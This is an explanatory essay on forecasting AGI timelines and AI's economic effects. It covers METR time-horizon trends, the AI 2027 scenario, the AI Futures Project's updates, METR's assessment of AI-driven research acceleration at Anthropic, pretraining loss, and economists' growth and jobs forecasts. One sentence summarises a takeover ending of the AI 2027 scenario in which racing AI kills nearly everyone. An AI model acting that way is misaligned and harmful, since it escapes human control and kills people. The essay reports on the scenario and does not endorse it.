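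Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Aschenbrenner had estimated that GPT-4 used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. After three years, these models therefore used at most about one order of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4, while his rate implies an increase of one and a half. Their abilities still improved enormously, so algorithms and better use of models must have contributed more than he allowed for. A forecast of this kind can be roughly right about total progress even if it is wrong about how much each source contributes.

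### From task length to a date

METR's time horizon measures what models can do, without relying on the school comparison. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

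If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, its future length is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months that have passed and d is the number of months per doubling. To find when it reaches some length H, one rearranges this to t = d × log₂(H/H₀). A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, the horizon must grow about 56-fold, which takes 5.8 doublings. That is 41 months if d is 7, and 23 months if d is 4. Counted from August 2025, the first gives the end of 2028 and the second July 2027.

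METR originally estimated d, the doubling time, at 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's later data, found that recent models had doubled their horizon about every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. It also plotted a path on which growth slows back to one doubling every 7 months by the end of 2026.

The threshold matters as much as the rate:

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Months if d = 7 | Months if d = 4 |
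|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 41 | 23 |
| 3 hours | Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 66 | 38 |
| 12 hours | Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 | 15 |
| 12 hours | Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |

The data don't show whether a month, a year or some other horizon is the right target. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used to assume that AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to take over coding at a leading company. In April 2026 he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

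The starting point is uncertain too. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. If d is 4 months, starting from 5 hours puts month-long tasks in October 2027, and starting from 66 hours puts them in July 2026.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month after about 18 months, instead of 23 with a constant doubling time. All the doubling times together add up to 40 months, so on paper the horizon becomes infinite by then. A forecaster who expects growth of this kind can put almost any threshold within a few years.

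Forecasters can make it harder to choose a curve just because it gives an exciting date by fitting several curves to older data and checking which best predicts newer data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, which it attributed to reasoning models. This test can't show which curve will stay accurate several years beyond the data, where most AGI thresholds lie.

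### Test tasks and OpenAI's research

METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clearer instructions and results that a computer can check. According to a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests.

OpenAI's records of its own research allow a comparison with real work. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, the latter up from 13% in March. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time is therefore probably no more than about three hours, although METR had estimated 12 hours for a model from February. Naam argues that this gap is widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more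 slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

Growth looks faster over a longer period. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At those success rates, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. So Naam has good evidence that test results overstate what agents can do in real research, but weaker evidence that real progress is slow. If real work lags the tests by a constant factor of four, the date is two doublings later, or eight months when d is 4. If the gap keeps widening, the delay is longer.

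These figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI has to estimate how long each task would take a person, and researchers may hand over different kinds of work as they learn what agents are good at. Success rates also vary widely by task. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A single time horizon hides these differences, which matter because a company that wants to automate all its research needs AI to do the hard parts too.

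### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025, turned such trends into a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help develop the next. The company has an AI that outdoes the best human programmers by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher that summer and superintelligence around the end of the year. The story has one ending in which the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down and people keep control.

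The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies, governments and AI systems, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers. They took the scenario's numbers from separate forecasts of computing power, task length and research speed. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in early 2026 is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and by March 2027 it is four times as fast.

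AI 2027 is named after a year that Kokotajlo and Lifland considered among the most likely for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, even though there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

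AI forecasts are usually lopsided, because a milestone can come only a little earlier than expected but can come decades later. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would take over coding by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A scenario describes only one path, and the most likely path often reaches the milestone before the median date.

### Adding AI's effect on AI research

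In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, released around the start of 2026, AI speeds up AI research, whereas a simple trend assumes that research continues at its usual pace. AI first speeds up coding, which lets researchers try more ideas. Later it also improves "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and the stronger AI that results speeds up research again. The available computing power limits each round because researchers still need it to test their ideas.

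For example, a milestone might be 24 months away at the normal pace of research. If AI makes research 1.2 times as fast for the first six months, 1.5 times as fast for the next six and twice as fast after that, the first year covers 16.2 months of normal progress. The remaining 7.8 months of progress take 3.9 months, so the milestone arrives after about 16 months.

The model's earliest major milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians for it moved forward twice before November:

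| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo lowered his threshold and shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. METR had released an improved version of its test, which showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with that trend.

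By August the group had become unhappy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that they did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred method used "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

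The date depends heavily on the present uplift, for which the evidence is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. In July, METR (2026) recommended great caution with such self-reports. It also noted that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code as before, but that more code does not translate easily into more research. It is clearer that uplift has increased, since AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down and later ones made them faster, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

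In one direct test, AI agents contributed little to research. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to shorten the training time of a small language model. Volunteers had been competing on this task since 2024 and had already made training more than 20 times faster, so the remaining improvements were hard to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and that the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1%, a rate the best agents could match only on small budgets.

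The complexity of the AI Futures model is another concern, because each added number could be wrong. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with only eight adjustable numbers, which in February predicted that 99% of AI research and development would be automated around 2032. Two forecasters can agree about how AI feeds back into AI research and still make predictions several years apart.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

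METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gave forecasters a measurement of the feedback. METR spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

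If AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose computing power and better algorithms each supply half of normal progress, as in Aschenbrenner's count. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, output depends on the square root of each, so tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

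Cotra estimates the necessary speed-up at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty. She raises her guess to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly close, though Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

Much of the evidence is hidden from the public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,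 research group says*. METR took no payment, so its assessment is more credible than the company's own. But outsiders can't check why METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, and METR thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the public part in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training models at scale to reason through problems. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the change, but that does not rule out a new training method. METR also agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The dispute is about why progress is still fast a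 year later. The index alone is not enough to settle this, and the evidence that might be is largely redacted.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that it saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. METR said it was not confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed most of the analysis behind the finding.

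### The November update

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report, which they said was the biggest reason for it. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. On this measure, actual progress was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

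They estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
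| Run the AI Futures model and keep only results with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

After seeing these results, all the authors settled on 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most of them use data from one company over about one year. The earliest date also depends on an odd selection of simulated futures. The model had given the November speed-up a very low probability, so the group discarded the great majority of them and used the few that matched. This is reasonable if the model is sound and its settings were wrong, but if the model leaves out something important, the remaining futures may match the present by accident and predict 2027 poorly. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When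 it also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date became later.

The update is stronger evidence that the group's earlier dates were too late than it is for 2027. The group was responding to a large, unexpected change in something forecasters had long wanted to measure. But to get a date from that change, it still had to extend a short and partly hidden record by another year.

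### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested the models on its own computer code and reported log-perplexity, a standard form of loss. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%. A score of 0.76 means a probability of about 47%.

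*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the 13 published models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Moving from 0.76 to that range would take about five to six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one. Pachocki says he does not know what those abilities will be, so this threshold is at least as arbitrary as a working month.

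The bend in the trend may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. That would affect the older comparisons more than the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on.

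If the bend is real, AI need not have caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research and unused computing power at once. A speedup of that kind would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He also thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. The 2026 figures therefore confirm that progress has sped up, but they are much weaker evidence that AI is already causing the speedup.

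Loss also misses everything that a model learns later, when developers use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and described this as a drawback of using loss to set limits on development. IT之家 reports figures from the post for four OpenAI models:

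| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points, and the one with the lowest loss ranks third. A forecast based only on loss would have missed the biggest advance of 2024, the arrival of reasoning models.

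### When a forecast changes what happens

A forecast of AI, unlike a forecast of the weather, can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. A prediction that AGI is near can bring it nearer by attracting money and staff to the companies building it. The same prediction can also lead people to slow AGI's development.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, the first being that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed laws that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls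 for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a rule would interrupt the feedback that the AI Futures model relies on with each new generation of models.

The delay may not have resulted from any single forecast, but slowing down for safety makes sense only if one expects progress to outpace safety, and that expectation is a forecast. The AI Futures Project hopes for a much stronger reaction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. If governments took that advice, the group's prediction for 2027 would probably fail because people had believed it.

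This is why the November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. The condition is sensible, but it could also be used to excuse a wrong forecast, since some company will always have delayed something. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is too little to excuse a large error. The forecast will have been wrong if there is still no superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028 and companies have done nothing more to slow down.

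## What is forecast for growth, jobs and daily life

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now predicts, that alone is not enough to forecast how fast the American economy will grow in 2030 or how many accountants it will employ. Those forecasts also depend on what share of the economy's work AI can do, how much cheaper it is than the people who do that work now, and how soon employers will use it. For example, a modest improvement in handling insurance claims would probably add more to output than the ability to prove famous theorems.

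Economists and AI forecasters fill these gaps so differently that they hardly seem to be discussing the same technology. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of their growth scenarios, including these:

| Forecast | Growth | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 0.66% in total, from AI alone | Productivity 0.7% higher |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total, from AI alone | World output 7% higher |
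| A model of an economy with AGI | 18% a year | Output 5.2 times as large |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% a year | Output 13.8 times as large |

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If restaurants make up 4% of the economy and find a way to cut their costs by 10%, the whole economy gains about 0.4%. For AI, the formula is

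gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks that AI takes over × average cost saving

For the first number, Acemoglu started from earlier research on which tasks language models could speed up, which implied that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's work. A study of computer vision had found that automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of the work it could affect, and he assumed the same would hold for AI in general over ten years. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of tasks.

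The estimate of the cost saving comes from experiments in which AI helped people with writing and customer service, cutting labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on the total cost is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

This is the gain over all ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. In a post titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blogger at the economics blog Marginal Revolution warned readers not to mistake it for a yearly figure, but would have found a yearly gain of about 0.7 percentage points plausible. Acemoglu thought even the ten-year total might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. He expected AI to save less in work that depends heavily on context and has no clear measure of success. In an early draft, this correction reduced the gain from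 0.71% to under 0.55%.

Someone who expects AGI soon would reject nearly every input. The 19.9% describes what people thought language models could do in 2023. The 23% comes from another kind of AI, at the prices of the time. The 27% measures how much AI helps a person who still does the job, so it leaves out the larger saving from an AI that does the job alone. The same formula gives very different results with other inputs:

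| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Automation pays for all of the 19.9% | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| AI helps with half of all tasks | 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| AI does half of all tasks at a fifth of the labour cost | 50% | 42.8% | 21.4% | 2.0% |

The last row would roughly double the American economy's recent growth rate of about 2.4% a year. That is still far below 18% or 30%. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so the last row is only a rough guide.

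Work that AI cannot do limits the gain too. If a product takes two hours of labour and AI removes one of them, output per hour doubles. It then stops rising, however much better AI gets at the first hour's work, until AI can also do the second hour's. Economists who expect modest growth usually think there will be a good deal of work that AI cannot do for a long time, while people who expect AGI by 2030 think AI will soon do that work as well.

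A company can save the cost of a task only once, so growth of 18% or more would require AI to keep producing new savings by speeding up research, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this omission its main objection to his estimate. It argues that productivity growth could double even if more fields of science merely came to rely on large amounts of computing power, and that Acemoglu dismissed such effects in a single sentence. This is a good objection to using 0.66% as a forecast of AI's total effect on the economy, but a weaker one to using it as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would save in existing work, which is what Acemoglu had data on.

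Some economists have modelled what happens if AI automates both production and research. In their models, growth can keep accelerating because a richer economy can build more AI, which makes further discoveries. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for such explosive growth. They gave it about a 50% chance of happening by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

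### Growth and employment under three scenarios

Most economic forecasts combine a guess about AI with a guess about the economy, so two people can disagree without knowing which guess they disagree about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about the two separately. Respondents forecast how capable AI would be by the end of 2030, and then what would happen to the American economy at each of three levels of capability. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters. In addition, 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

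In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and it reviews scientific literature as well as a capable doctoral student. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It is better than every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and it does years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI must do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do it today, but employers need not have adopted it yet.

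On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for yearly growth and for the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, both overall and if the rapid scenario comes true:

| Group | Growth 2025–29 | If rapid | Growth 2045–49 | If rapid | In the labour force, 2050 | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
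| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists thought AI would probably improve a great deal by 2030, but they expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. The reason they gave most often was that AI would spread into ordinary use slowly and unevenly. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips to offset part of the gain. Even so, their forecast was higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same years. They expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year around 2030, up from about 1%. If AI accounts for the whole difference, its yearly contribution is about three times what Acemoglu estimated.

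Their forecast for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people in most kinds of work by 2030, is harder to understand. They expected the economy to be growing more slowly twenty years later than it did between 1951 and 1973, when growth averaged about 4%. Some respondents thought that social unrest or a mass departure from the workforce might hold growth back. Otherwise, the economists must either expect employers to leave most of this capability unused for decades or not have fully accepted the scenario. They were also unsure of their forecast, with a median range for growth in the late 2040s of 1% to 7%.

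Karger and colleagues also found that people disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI to arrive at different times. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly share the same economic reasoning and differ about AI. If Karger and colleagues are right, knowing when AGI will arrive would leave most of the economic dispute unresolved.

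The researchers estimated that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. They compared the economists' forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force, which were 55.0% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. They applied the 4.2-point gap to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, which gives roughly 11 million, and rounded down. Calling these "lost jobs" is imprecise, because someone who loses a job and keeps looking for another is still in the labour force. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was about 5% of the labour force, and about 6% in the rapid scenario.

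These medians do not show the small chance of a much more drastic outcome. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual distributions for the rapid scenario, they found about a one in seven chance that less than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. In that case, tens of millions of people would have stopped working or looking for work.

The economists expected personal care workers, health professionals and soldiers to gain jobs by 2030 and clerks and assemblers to lose them. Their answers were unrelated to a widely used measure of how much language models can speed up work in each occupation. They seem to have considered the need for physical presence, long-term occupational decline and the demand for care at least as much as AI.

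Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although weighting the answers for experience and region changed the results little. The survey also closed in February 2026, before the AI Futures Project and others had seen most of the year's evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

### Work, electricity and companionship

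The LEAP panel, whose members forecast AGI for about 2050, has also predicted what ordinary life will be like in 2030. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected the following for the United States:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | About 4% | 18% |
| Electricity used by AI | About 1% | 7% |
| Adults using AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
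| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | Not given | 20% |

If AI saves as much in each assisted hour as in the experiments Acemoglu used, the forecast rise in the share of work hours assisted by AI from 4% to 18% would increase productivity by about 2% (0.14 × 0.144), three times his figure in about half the time. Hours only approximate his share of tasks, since an hour of a surgeon's work is worth more than an hour of a clerk's. But the comparison suggests that the panel differs from him mainly over how widely people will use AI, and that it could expect this wider use without expecting AI to replace anyone.

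Researchers' estimates of the share of hours assisted by AI in late 2024 range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and the panel saw an older estimate of 2%. Its members were more confident that the share would rise. The median expert gave a 75% chance that at least 9% of hours would be AI-assisted in 2030. Members of the public expected 10%, while the experts expected 18%.

"Companionship" here includes emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships, so someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day counts the same as someone with an AI partner. The experts expected the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day to double again, to 30% by 2040. Over the same period, they expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise only from 7% to 12%.

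The experts disagreed more about effects that depend on scientific discovery. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with recent AI to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. A later round covered the benefits of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and of a ten-year rise in life expectancy. As the title indicates, the panel did not expect a matching rise in happiness.

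For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), researchers at Elon University in North Carolina asked 301 technology experts how adapting to AI would change twelve human traits over the next ten years. The experts expected mostly harm to nine of the traits, including empathy, mental well-being and the willingness to think deeply. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The experts were not a random sample of any profession, so the results describe only those who chose to answer. The study is more useful as a record of their worries than as an estimate of how likely those worries are to come true.

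### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest argument for gradual change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton University computer scientists who wrote it, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that change would be gradual even if AI research kept advancing, because faster invention shortens only the first of several steps. After someone invents a method, someone else has to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change.

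Their main historical example is electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive. Owners who merely switched to electric power gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. No one knew in advance how to do this, so each industry had to experiment.

They expect AI to meet similar obstacles, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect the infection. After such an experience, hospitals will test the next tool slowly, even if it is good.

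Even where safety is less of a concern, much of what an organisation's staff know is not written down. An AI running the small office in the earlier example would have to learn that the landlord agrees to repairs only by telephone and that one client always pays late. It could learn this only by working there, and the next office would work differently. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and retraining. This took more than two decades because developers could allow only cautious trials on real roads, whereas a chess program can safely play millions of games against itself in hours.

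They therefore think good test results are weak evidence of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a court filing takes judgement about strategy, and there is no single correct answer to score it against.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 reply to critics, they argue that ChatGPT's reaching 100 million users in two months shows how quickly curious people will try a free product. A year later, the number of users had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1%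 of users chose them on any given day.

Their critics mostly accept that organisations are slow. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion takes time in dangerous fields, but argues that the essay still understates a technology that might change what it means to be human more than any earlier one. *Lab vs. Life* looks for the assumptions behind the slow forecast, and its subtitle asks what would follow if developers could not build AGI in an ivory tower. Diffusion will be slow if an AI has to learn each job in the workplace, but if a company can train a general ability to learn jobs, much less of the work has to happen separately in each industry.

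Aschenbrenner's idea of AI as a remote colleague also weakens the comparison with electricity. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, a capable AI could read the company's records, ask the staff how things work and propose a reorganisation. An employer who already knows how to manage a remote worker might need to change very little. But even a brilliant new employee needs time to learn the job, and greater intelligence does not settle who is legally responsible when an AI makes a mistake.

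Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, thought the main disagreement was over whether AI will improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement would make little difference, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. That concession matters more now than it did in 2025 because METR estimates that AI has been speeding up progress at Anthropic, although the estimate concerns the pace of invention and their argument is about what happens after that.

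Adoption in 2026 gives each side some support. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that about 20% of American firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, and that more than 40% of employed people say they use it at work. All the surveys show rapid growth. Most firms that have adopted AI use it in only one or two parts of the business, or use it rarely. The number of users has therefore grown much faster than firms have reorganised, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the large gains depend on that reorganisation.

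The slow view seems most convincing for hospitals, courts and other places where errors can do serious harm and rules are strict. It is less convincing for software and remote office work, because the product is already digital and OpenAI's researchers reorganised much of their own work around agents within months. If AI spreads at such different speeds, some occupations could change drastically while national statistics hardly move.

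### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He also suggested that it could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. SIEPR's review leaves out "entry-level" and gives his forecast as half of white-collar jobs, which would affect far more people. Amodei's unemployment range is well above the economists' forecast of 5% or 6% in 2030, but his warning is only about what could happen.

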